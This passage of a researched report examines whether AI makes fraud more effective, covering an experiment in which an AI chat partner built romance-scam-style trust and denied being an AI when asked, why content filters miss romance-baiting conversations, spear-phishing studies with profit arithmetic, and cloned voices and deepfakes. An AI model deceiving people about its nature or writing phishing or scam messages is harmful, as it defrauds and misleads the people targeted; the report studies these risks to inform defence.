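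The human partner recommended a puzzle game and the AI partner recommended a productivity tool, each with a different pretext. Some people who would never download a game might well try an app for organising their day. This difference doesn't affect the trust scores, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the gap in installations came from trust.

The 46% is also weak evidence of how many people would hand over money. All the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers had good reason to think the app was safe. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) calls the harmless app "sketchy" and presents the result as a finding about scammers, although no scammers took part and nobody was asked for money.

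The choice of human partners could have biased the result in either direction. Gressel and colleagues point out that university staff lack a real scammer's months of practice and the desperation of someone who faces punishment for missing a quota, so real scammers might have done better. But the staff had far more time for each person than Koorimannil did. Warmer or funnier staff might also have closed the gap in scores. The AI ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are considerably more capable.

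The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that an AI can earn more emotional trust in a week than a briefly trained person doing it as part of a day job. It gives weak evidence about obedience and none about whether AI would beat an experienced fraudster.

### A new lever, or steadier attention?

Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the human. Their remarks suggest why they preferred the AI. One called it "a very good listener" that was interested in everything they said, and said that it "made me feel heard and understood". Another found its company "almost addictive".

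None of this requires a new means of persuasion, since human swindlers have always relied on getting their victims to like them. A Manhattan prosecutor who handles crimes against older people told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that romance scammers "are very attentive" and that this works. The same article describes a woman who left her home to live in a hotel with a swindler named Nelson, which "felt like a fairy tale". Nelson gave her more attention than any chatbot can, but he could do that for only a few people at a time.

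AI may persuade people in a new way if they confide more freely in something that can't judge them or gossip. That can hardly have played much part here, because the volunteers thought they were texting a person. However, when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which. The paper attributes this to hindsight, with people reinterpreting oddities they had explained away at the time. Some did have suspicions during the study. One volunteer asked about it because the answers were so "nice and caring", and accepted the denial. A few others may have half known and felt freer because of it, but the study didn't test this. Claims about bonds with chatbots that are openly machines need separate evidence.

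The other possible explanation is that the AI wrote things no person would have thought to write. To test this, the researchers would have needed one group of human partners who sent the AI's replies at the same pace, and another who wrote their own messages but could give each volunteer as much time as the AI did. Workers in the compounds already paste in replies from ChatGPT every day, but nobody has published how much money they bring in compared with workers who write their own messages.

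Without those groups, the simplest explanation is that the AI pays steadier attention, which would make its advantage one of degree. People can mean two things when they call an AI consistent. Consistency of persona means that the character keeps the same name, job and story about a late husband from one week to the next. Consistency of effort means that the hundredth reply of the day shows as much interest as the first.

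Compounds had largely solved the first problem before language models arrived. Mila's script gives every worker the same memories to draw on, so several people can play her in turn. The AI in the experiment was rather bad at this. It forgot one volunteer's name and sometimes introduced itself to someone it had already met. Volunteers accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", presumably because people forget things too.

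Effort is harder to script. A script can include a question about the target's day, but it can't make a frightened worker with 100 open conversations care about the answer or notice that the target sounded sad. The university staff weren't frightened, and the conversations were part of their job, but they could still get bored or tired. An AI doesn't get bored or tired, and it can respond to every small disclosure with a friendly question. That fits the scores, in which the AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and connection and less certain on reliability.

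A devoted human could match this for one person, or perhaps five. A syndicate that automated trust-building could offer it to everyone who answered the first text, and would have less need to screen out people who take a long time to persuade. Screening now protects some of these people, because a target who replies slowly and keeps asking awkward questions isn't worth a week of a worker's time. If a program did the work, that target could easily be worth pursuing. This prediction follows from the economics of the scam, and no one has yet observed it happening.

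### Why content filters miss the scam

Companies that offer language models also offer filters, separate programs that check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building. A language model wrote the conversations using tactics from a real scam playbook, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. For comparison, the researchers also tested the filters on invented tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. If a filter flagged even one message, they counted the whole conversation as flagged.

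| Conversations flagged (%) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The paper reports that the filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, although its table shows that they flagged some. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that all were false alarms. OpenAI's filter, for instance, classed a playful remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. It may have flagged more of these conversations than ordinary chats partly because they ran to hundreds of messages, any of which could trigger a false alarm.

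OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, and they missed the tax scams as well as the romance-baiting ones, so we can learn little about romance scams in particular from their results. Meta's result is more informative because its filter caught nearly all the tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands, but none of the romance-baiting ones.

A filter that reads one message at a time can't detect the scam, because each message looks kind and the harm lies in where the conversation is heading. Victims gave the researchers real scam messages, including "Don't forget to have lunch on time!", which a loving parent could have sent. Even a filter that read the whole conversation might find only a warm friendship, because the demand for money comes after the handover, from a senior scammer who may not be using the AI.

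## Does AI make phishing cheaper, more convincing or better targeted?

In phishing, the sender poses as someone legitimate and tries to get a click, a password or a payment. This often takes a single email, whereas a romance scam takes weeks. In bulk phishing, everyone gets the same text. Spear phishing messages are written for one particular person, whom someone used to have to research first.

Phishing exchanges are short, so researchers can test them with simulated emails and add up what the emails cost to write. It is therefore easier with phishing than with romance scams to tell whether AI makes the fraud cheaper or more effective.

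### What a fraud earns

A simple equation gives the return on a fraud:

Profit = (people contacted × share who respond × share of those who pay × average payment) − fixed cost − (people contacted × cost per person)

The fixed cost is whatever the fraudster spends before contacting anyone, such as the cost of building a tool or a fake website.

Suppose a fraudster has a list of 1,000 people. One in ten responds, one in 20 of those pays, and the average payment is $500, so the fraud brings in $2,500. Setting up the fraud costs $500. If a person researches and writes each email at a cost of $5, the fraudster loses $3,000. If software writes equally good emails for five cents each, the fraudster makes $1,950. The table repeats the calculation for a poorer group and a smaller one.

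| Group (invented numbers) | Money brought in | Profit at $5 per email | Profit at 5 cents per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, average payment $500 | $2,500 | −$3,000 | $1,950 |
| 1,000 people, average payment $150 | $750 | −$4,750 | $200 |
| 300 people, average payment $500 | $750 | −$1,250 | $235 |

A longer list wouldn't help a fraudster who pays $5 per email, because each person on it brings in only $2.50 on average. If the targets were richer and the average payment were $2,000, each person would bring in $10 and the emails would be worth writing by hand. The cost of labour therefore protects poorer people, much as it protects hesitant targets in romance scams. Software that writes emails more cheaply removes that protection, even if the emails are no better.

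### A tie at four cents an email

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of these costs in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

| Email | Fitted to | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
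| Control, adapted from ordinary spam | University people in general | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Students and researchers, with one text for all | 54% |
| Written by AI | Each recipient | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human help | Each recipient | 56% |

For the AI groups, one model searched the web for public information about each person and another wrote the email. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it described the wrong person. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person. The AI did it for about four cents. Human help raised the click rate only from 54% to 56%, which is less than one extra click in groups of this size.

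Equal success at a much lower cost is consistent with AI changing only the delivery of phishing. However, the tie is weak evidence that the AI and the experts are equally persuasive. With 24 people in one group and 26 in the other, the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts sent everyone the same invitation to join a research project, with a supposed researcher's name and a deadline. The AI tailored its emails using research on each person, but they got no more clicks than the experts' email, which relied on a good guess about what students want. A threat to students' course registration worked in a similar way in the 2017 experiment described earlier. Heiding and colleagues note that sending everyone the same email would probably work less well with a larger and more varied audience.

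The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), also reports that a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Of the people who received those emails, 72% clicked, compared with about five of the other 13 (38%). If the error attracted clicks, the AI did better than the email the experts meant to send. But with so few people, the difference in click rates could easily be chance.

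### When the software pays for itself

Heiding and colleagues also estimated how many people a fraudster would have to email to recover the cost of building such a tool. They put that cost at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time, and used an industry figure of $136 for the average payment. Nobody had credible data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they borrowed low, middle and high conversion rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9% from legitimate marketing.

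At the middle rate, each AI email brings in about $1.72 (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136) and costs about nine cents to send, including a minute of cheap labour. That leaves $1.63 per email, so an attacker would have to email about 9,900 people to recover the tool's $16,120 cost. The break-even point is 2,832 people at the high rate and 45,860 at the low rate.

Both versions of the paper also say that AI is more profitable than human experts for groups of around 5,000. At the middle and low rates, though, using AI to target a group that size would still lose money.

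The comparison also depends heavily on what the human writer earns, because cheap labour makes automation less attractive, as it does in the scam compounds. The 2024 version used an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, and its figures imply that AI overtakes the experts at about 6,200 people. The 2026 version used a global average of $2.25, which moves the crossover to about 15,500, although the text still contains the figure 5,000.

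The fixed cost could also be far lower than $16,120. Someone who bought a finished tool for $1,000 (an invented price) would break even after about 600 emails at the middle rate.

### Larger tests on university staff

Heiding and colleagues tested volunteers who were expecting marketing emails, and most studies of employees have found much lower click rates than theirs. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large comparisons, on about 9,000 employees of a public university. In lateral phishing, a fraudster takes over one account in an organisation and uses it to write to the owner's colleagues, so the emails come from a real address.

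Overall, the AI's emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals. The two kinds did about equally well when the email appeared to come from a supervisor, but the AI's did significantly better when the text referred to current events at the university. When the researchers questioned 34 employees who had entered their login details, the main reasons they gave were who the sender was, how relevant the email seemed and how urgent it was. Fraudsters exploited all three long before AI. The study used fixed texts, so it didn't test what happens when a model writes a separate email to each person.

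In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested AI-personalized phishing in an experiment with 7,741 employees of a German university. Given only an email address, their software read up to five web pages about the person, wrote a short profile and composed an email to match. Other employees received one of two generic emails, one written by AI and one by people. A senior researcher also wrote personalized emails to 100 people using the same kind of information, with five minutes to read and two to write for each.

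The AI's tailored emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for generic emails written by AI and 4.1% for generic emails written by people. The researcher's tailored emails got clicks from 24.2% of recipients (24 clicks from the 99 emails that arrived).

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate. That overstates its effect, because everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while most people who received a generic one had none. About 600 recipients of generic emails did have public information, and comparing them with the people who received tailored emails is fairer.

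| Clicked (%) | AI, tailored | AI, generic | Human, generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little public information | 12.7 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| A medium amount | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| A lot | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| None | Not tested | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Among people with public information, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 6.8% when AI wrote them and 4.9% when humans did. Tailoring therefore raised clicks by about half compared with the AI's generic email and doubled them compared with the human one. These estimates are rough because each generic figure in the first three rows comes from only about 100 people. The generic emails also used different stories. The human one was about resetting a password, like the emails in the university's earlier training, so employees may have learned to spot it.

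Tailoring made almost no difference for the people with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues suggest that a model given a long profile paraphrases more and uses fewer specific details. The typical email repeated 17% of the profile's words for this group and 18% for the others, which only slightly supports this explanation. Another possibility is that people with long public profiles are often senior academics who get many unexpected invitations and have learned to ignore them.

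The researcher's lead over the AI is too large to be due to chance, though it may reflect one writer's skill. People also did better than an earlier model, GPT-4, in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment by Heiding and other colleagues. GPT-4's emails got clicks from up to 44% of recipients, compared with up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques.

The lead may not last, because Czybik and colleagues used only models that a fraudster could run privately, some of them small, and today's best models are far more capable. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the private models. The university had warned all employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate. Heiding and colleagues' 54% and Czybik and colleagues' 10% come from such different conditions that neither is a good estimate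 of how often real phishing succeeds.

### A test on older people

University staff and students are used to email and are often trained to handle it. Reuters (2025) worked with Heiding to test older people, whom fraudsters often target. They sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California, and about 11% clicked.

That is about twice the 5.8% that the security company Proofpoint found when its clients sent test emails to their own employees, but the comparison doesn't show that AI writes better phishing emails. The reporters had generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. Each volunteer received several, so they had more than one chance to click. Nobody in the test received an email written by a person. The result shows that current chatbots can write emails that work on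 some older people, but crude scams also work on some of them.

The emails made familiar offers. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on one that promised discounts for seniors, though he later said, "I don't really need a discount." The previous Christmas, he had also responded to a real scam, giving his card details to pay a fake delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. A click adds to the share of people who respond, the second term of the equation, but the fraudster earns nothing unless the payment also goes through.

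### Why some personal details backfire

Targeting in fraud means both choosing whom to approach and tailoring the message to that person. Most of the evidence is about tailoring. Czybik and colleagues found that more information about someone doesn't guarantee a more effective email. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examines which details help and which make people suspicious.

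In one study, 180 working adults in the United States gave their workplace, name, job title and responsibilities, along with the first name of a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. This produced 1,436 usable ratings.

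| Level | What the model was told | Convincingness (0 to 100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each extra level raised convincingness by 2.40 points and the odds of intending to click by 28%, enough to take a person from a 32% chance to about 37%. The increase wasn't steady. Only the fourth level differed clearly from the first in how many people would click, which suggests that the coworker and the project accounted for most of the increase.

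The most detailed emails may have done well because they mentioned a colleague. When a named sender referred to the participant's real coworker, 47.3% said they would click, compared with 31.0% when the email came from a department or organisation. But every email that mentioned the coworker was also at the fourth, most detailed level, so the study can't separate the effect of mentioning the coworker from that of the other details.

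Personal details didn't always help. When participants explained their ratings, a third of their comments about personal relevance were negative. One email told a participant to fetch some lesson plans, and the participant wrote, "I don't do lesson plans." Another mentioned an events team that the participant's workplace didn't have. Some emails were too vague about a conference or a project to be believable.

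A wrong detail about someone's job backfires because the recipient can check it instantly, whereas a bulk email about a parcel makes few claims that a reader can test. Correct details suggest that the sender belongs to the same workplace, so a mistake exposes the sender as an outsider. The participants had supplied the basic facts themselves, so many of the mistakes came from what the model added to make a story. A fraudster relying on web searches would make more mistakes, since some of the facts would be out of date or about somebody else.

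Accurate details can still seem suspicious when they arrive by email. Of 62 comments about how the message arrived, 58 were negative. One participant would expect to find a shared document in Microsoft Teams, and another would expect a phone call. A model can find a person's job title on a public page, but it is much less likely to find information about how that person's office shares files.

The participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing, and the links didn't work, so the 43% doesn't show how many people would click on such an email at work. The comparison between levels is more reliable, because each person rated emails from all four levels. But someone looking for signs of fraud may notice a wrong detail that a busy employee would miss, so the survey may exaggerate how much mistakes reduce a real fraudster's success.

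Detailed emails may also stay undiscovered for longer. Among people who wouldn't click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If the same happens in real workplaces, security staff will hear about these emails later and have less time to warn others.

There is much less evidence on whether AI helps fraudsters choose their targets. When Heiding and colleagues estimated profits, they assumed that the fraudster knows nothing about how rich or trusting anyone is. In the German experiment, the people about whom the most information was public clicked least, so targeting prominent people would have reduced clicks, though they may have more to steal.

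### The cost per person changes most

The next table uses the equation to calculate what 1,000 emails would earn at the click rates from the German experiment. With the $136 payment and the middle conversion rate from Heiding and colleagues, each click is worth about $3.20. The two wages for the human writer are also theirs, and the table leaves out fixed costs.

| Emails to 1,000 people | Clicks | Cost of writing | Profit |
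|---|---|---|---|
| One generic email, written by a person | 49 | Almost nothing | $157 |
| Tailored by AI | 100 | $30 | $290 |
| Tailored by a person paid $2.25 an hour | 242 | $263 | $511 |
| Tailored by a person paid $34.55 an hour | 242 | $4,031 | −$3,257 |

The AI's emails get fewer than half as many clicks as the human writer's, but they cost about a ninth as much as the cheaper writer's and less than a hundredth as much as the more expensive writer's. The cheaper writer still earns more from 1,000 targets, but would need 117 hours to write to them all. In that time, the AI could write to more than 9,000 people on a single graphics processor and earn about $2,700. A patient fraudster with a short list and very cheap labour might still prefer a person, but for almost anyone else the lower cost outweighs the lost clicks.

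Whether AI makes phishing more convincing depends on what it replaces. In the German experiment, it did worse than a skilled person who spent seven minutes on each email. It did better than bulk email, and it was never worth a fraudster's time to spend seven minutes on most people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* had already argued that fraudsters would have less reason to send generic emails once tailored ones cost little more.

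Many people may therefore get more convincing phishing emails than before, even if AI never becomes more persuasive than a good human writer. For the recipient, this is still ordinary spear phishing, delivered in a new way. None of these experiments provides good evidence that AI can do anything in a phishing email that a person with enough time could not.

Better models could still raise profits, but almost entirely by persuading more people, because writing the messages already costs so little. If a current model matched the researcher's 24.2%, the AI's profit in the table would rise from $290 to about $740.

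Nobody has measured whether AI changes the share of people who go on to pay, or how much they pay. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the work of turning a click into money, which they say probably makes their profit estimates too high. If that work took ten minutes per click at the American wage, it would cost $5.76, more than the $3.20 the click is worth.

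## How much fraud uses AI, and what do cloned voices and faces add?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime, first counted AI-related complaints separately for 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints out of 1,008,597, or about 2%. They account for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses, or about 4%. There are no earlier figures to compare, so these can't show whether AI's share is growing.

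### Why the average loss is higher

AI-related complaints report an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Investment fraud, which takes large sums from people with or without AI, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. It accounts for $632 million of the $893 million lost in AI-related complaints, so the higher average doesn't by itself show that AI makes fraud more persuasive.

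If AI made no difference to how much people lose, in investment fraud or in everything else, the AI-related complaints would still average about $33,600 because so many of them concern investments. The type of fraud therefore explains about two-thirds of the gap. The result is similar if we leave out the many complaints for which the FBI lists no crime type.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Their average loss | Average loss in all complaints |
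|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance and family emergencies | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Technical support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Posing as government | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |

The pattern varies by type of fraud. People who mentioned AI in a romance or technical-support complaint lost less than the average for that type. The largest difference is in business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payments, but it is based on only 135 complaints, so a few very large thefts could account for it.

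### What victims notice

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI. A complaint from someone who lost money to a fake AI trading robot would count, even if a person wrote every message. So would a complaint from someone who wrongly guessed that a fluent stranger was using a chatbot.

Victims probably fail to notice AI far more often than they wrongly suspect it. All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work, yet AI comes up in only 6% of investment fraud complaints and 3% of romance fraud complaints. A victim can't tell that a scam worker used a chatbot to correct a message's grammar. People over 60 filed a fifth of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones, perhaps because they are less likely to suspect AI or face different frauds.

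The FBI also thinks many victims don't realise AI was involved, but its argument is weak. It infers this from the gap between the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud as a whole and the $632 million linked to AI. The gap would be the same if most of those frauds had used no AI.

Most victims never file a complaint, but surveys can still count them. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. About a tenth of respondents described a scam in their household, and 12% of those scams included AI or a deepfake, a synthetic recording that imitates a real person. That 12% represents only about 60 scams, so the true figure could easily be 9% or 15%.

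Gallup's share may be higher than the FBI's partly because Gallup asked about AI directly, while the FBI counted only people who happened to mention it. The two also cover different frauds. People reported only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey to the Federal Trade Commission or federal police, and were much more likely to report large losses than small ones. The average loss in the survey was $5,578, about a quarter of the FBI's average. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect, so its figure also depends on what people noticed.

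Some larger estimates add no new evidence about AI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a consumer group's estimate that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025. The group adjusted the FBI's data upward to account for unreported losses, and its figures for total losses and AI-enabled fraud are both about seven times the FBI's. If AI frauds go unreported more or less often than others, the AI figure is wrong.

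Police elsewhere often don't count crimes that use AI. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, a written reply to a legislator in July 2026, says the police have no figures on the use of AI in blackmail because they treat AI as a tool rather than a category of crime.

### Gangs that buy AI tools

Payment records can reveal the use of AI that victims never noticed. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, looked for scams whose operators had paid vendors of face-swapping software, deepfake tools or language models. Burns Koven (2026) gave the results to a US Senate committee in January in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. Scams whose operators had paid these vendors took an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for those without such payments. They also received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89.

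Richer gangs may buy more of everything, so AI may not be what made these gangs richer. A group with 300 staff has more use for a face-swapping subscription than two people with a laptop, and more money to pay for it. Chainalysis's other comparisons support this explanation. Scams whose operators bought ready-made phishing kits took in 688 times as much as ordinary scams, and those whose operators bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. If these ratios measured what each purchase achieved, a bulk order of social media accounts would be worth about 50 times as much to a gang as AI. It is more plausible that big operations are the ones that make such purchases.

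The comparison group is also not free of AI, because a gang that used the free version of ChatGPT, or paid for its tools by card, would count as having no link to an AI vendor. This could make the effect of AI look smaller than it is, while differences in gang size could make it look larger. Comparing the same gangs before and after their first purchase would help separate the effect of AI from that of size.

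Burns Koven argues that AI helps gangs manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first claim better. The median scam linked to AI took $4,838 a day, against $518 for the others. Dividing these medians by the average number of transfers gives about $138 per transfer with AI and $133 without. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians and averages, but it gives no sign that people sent more money at a time. Nobody outside the gangs knows how many people they contacted, so the success rate per target is unknown. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* takes the figures to mean that the deception is unchanged and "the expensive part of running it stopped being expensive".

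Chainalysis sells its tracing software to banks, businesses and governments, including the US government, and in its testimony it recommended that they use more technology of this kind. The company therefore has a reason to present AI fraud as a serious threat and cryptocurrency tracing as part of the answer, though this doesn't make the payment data wrong.

### How a voice becomes proof

A cloned voice or face gives the target evidence that the caller is someone they already know, which better wording can't do.

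*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains how voice cloning works. One part of the program, the encoder, reduces a recording to a numerical description of what makes the voice distinctive. The decoder then uses that description to produce speech in that voice from any text. A fraudster who has a recording of the target's sister can type a sentence and generate audio that sounds like her saying it.

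Techniques for making one speaker sound like another are some 65 years older than generative AI, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023). In the early 2020s, a few seconds to a few minutes of recorded speech became enough to copy a voice the program had not been trained on, and cheap commercial services began to offer this to anyone. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A magician charged $150 to make the recording, using a service that cost as little as $5 a month.

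A familiar voice or face strengthens several old tactics. An order carries more authority when it seems to come from the target's own boss rather than from a stranger who claims the title. Fear is stronger when the person in trouble sounds like the target's child. A deadline also works better, because a target who recognises the caller feels no need to spend time checking who it is. Recognising a voice or face used to be a way to confirm someone's identity, and most people did it without thinking.

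### Can people hear the difference?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested this check with 604 listeners. They used a commercial tool to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings each. Most of the test clips were short, averaging about five seconds.

In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices might be artificial.

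| Pair of clips | Judged to be the same person (median listener) |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% |

The last row shows that people weren't answering "same" every time. They could tell similar speakers apart, but they usually took the clone for the real person.

In the second experiment, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and knew it might be AI. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. In earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues review, accuracy was between 70% and 80%, but the clones were less advanced. Cloning tools have had two years to improve since this experiment, so people may well do worse now.

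Mistaking real voices for clones is as much of a problem as missing the clones. Suppose someone gets 100 calls in a relative's voice and ten are clones, a proportion invented for illustration. At the rates in the experiment, they would correctly suspect about six of the clones but also about 29 of the 90 genuine calls. Only about one in six of the calls they suspected would be fake. Someone who has hung up on a real relative a few times will probably stop relying on their suspicions.

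None of the listeners knew the speakers, and a mother might notice a wrong turn of phrase that a stranger would miss. But the listeners were calm and had nothing to lose, while the mother may be hearing her son crying over a bad phone line. The experiments measured whether people recognised a voice, so we don't know from them how many would have sent money.

The evidence on faces is more mixed. Studies that Barrington and colleagues cite found that people did no better than chance at judging whether a photograph of a face was real. For video, accuracy ranged from slightly better than chance to at least 80%. The highest accuracy was for political speeches, where most viewers know the speaker well.

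Fake faces can also pass automated identity checks. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ13* describes a gang that put deepfaked portraits on identity cards that people had reported lost. The portraits passed online banking systems' facial recognition checks, and the gang opened 19 accounts. The deepfakes didn't persuade anyone, but they gave the gang the accounts that fraudsters need to move money.

### The video call at Arup

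The best-known case of a cloned face comes from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm. In January 2024, an employee there got an email about confidential transactions that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious. The sender then invited him to a group video conference, where the people he saw "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized", police told CNN, as quoted by Dezeen. He put his doubts aside and made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million, according to Fortune (2024). He discovered the fraud only when he contacted headquarters.

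Everyone on the call except him was fake. Baron Chan, a police officer, said the fraudsters had built the deepfakes from video and audio on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, another written reply to a legislator, the fraudsters had recorded the whole conference in advance, so nobody on the screen could answer a question. After the fake officer gave his instructions, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining orders by instant message.

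Nearly all the tactics in this fraud were old. The officer's rank gave the instructions authority, and the confidentiality of the transactions gave the employee a reason not to ask around. The colleagues on the screen played the same role as the accomplices in the Monte card game. The abrupt ending also served a purpose. Chan said in The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* that such fraudsters usually claim to be very busy and leave right after giving instructions, so that the victim never asks for clarification.

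The employee had doubted the email, but the deepfake overcame his suspicion by letting him see and hear what seemed to be several people he knew. Until recently, that would have been an excellent reason to believe the email. An ordinary email fraud would have had to overcome his doubts with more emails, and might well have failed.

It is harder to say how often this works. The theft came close to the $30 million that the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025, so one success can dominate a year's figures. But companies that spot a fake call have little reason to publicise it, and no one knows how many such calls have failed. By the end of May 2024, Hong Kong police had recorded only three deepfake frauds since they began counting in 2023. The city had 43,212 cases of deception of all kinds in 2025, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation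 in Hong Kong*. In another of the three deepfake cases, a fake chief financial officer held a video conference of nearly 30 minutes with an employee of a trading company and told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million (about $500,000).

### A call from a daughter

Family-emergency frauds use a cloned voice in much the same way. In an invented but typical call, a woman hears her daughter sobbing. The daughter says she has hit someone with the car and is at a police station. After ten seconds a man takes the phone and says he is the daughter's lawyer. He says he needs $9,000 for bail before the court closes at four, and he asks the mother not to call anyone because the case is sensitive.

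The clone speaks for only ten seconds. Sobbing hides its flaws, and the lawyer takes over before the mother can ask anything that only her daughter would know. He then uses authority, a deadline and secrecy, as the caller from the bank did. In the older version of this fraud, a stranger says "Grandma, it's me" and hopes she will supply a name. This fails if she notices the voice is wrong. A good clone prevents that failure and leaves the rest of the call unchanged.

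Many fake emergency calls succeed without a familiar voice. A woman in her forties told Gallup that she had posted online about her two missing cats. Someone rang, claiming to be from the sheriff's department, and passed her to a supposed emergency vet who wanted about $780 for surgery. "Every question I asked, they had the perfect answer," she said. The scam was discovered when her husband called the real police. The fraudsters used her public post and posed as people she had never met, so they didn't need to imitate a voice she knew.

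Reported losses to calls that fake a family emergency with a cloned voice are small so far. The FBI puts them at more than $5 million in 2025, about 0.6% of all reported AI-related losses. Some families surely never report these calls, and some who do can't tell whether the voice was cloned or imitated by a person.

### Old impersonation and scarce proof

There is a good case that cloning changes little. Fraudsters have always pretended to be other people, and most still do it without copying a voice or a face. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mention AI, and those 135 account for about 1% of the losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that impersonation in cryptocurrency scams grew by 1,400% in a year. One of its leading examples is a road-toll text message campaign, which Burns Koven traces to a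 kit with hundreds of fake website templates. Fraudsters can also use a real person's account instead of inventing an identity. One woman told Gallup that she got a request for $60 from a friend's hijacked social media account. The friend sometimes asked for money when times were hard, so "it didn't seem off".

The case for AI adding something new is that these earlier impersonations all worked only if the target couldn't see or hear the person being impersonated. A careful target could ask to speak to the friend, which usually ended the fraud. A few gifted mimics could have passed that test, but a fraudster couldn't hire one for every target. Seeing and hearing someone was good evidence because it was so hard to fake. The Arup employee got better evidence than most people would think to ask for, without insisting on anything unusual, and was still misled. Romance scammers use brief face-swapped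 calls to address the same kind of doubt.

By the test set out at the start, cloning is not a new kind of persuasion. The mother sends money because she loves her daughter and believes she is hearing her, and a perfect human mimic would have the same effect.

Voice cloning can imitate a different relative for each of a thousand targets, which no group of people could do, so it is more than a cheaper way of doing something common. It is therefore best described as new in degree when the voice belongs to someone the target knows, though this judgement is provisional. A firm one would need a trial comparing how many people comply after hearing the cloned voice with how many comply after hearing the same script in an unfamiliar voice. When the caller claims to be a stranger from the bank, the same software is new only in delivery, since the target has no memory of the voice to compare it with.

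## Do chatbots persuade through pressure or through information?

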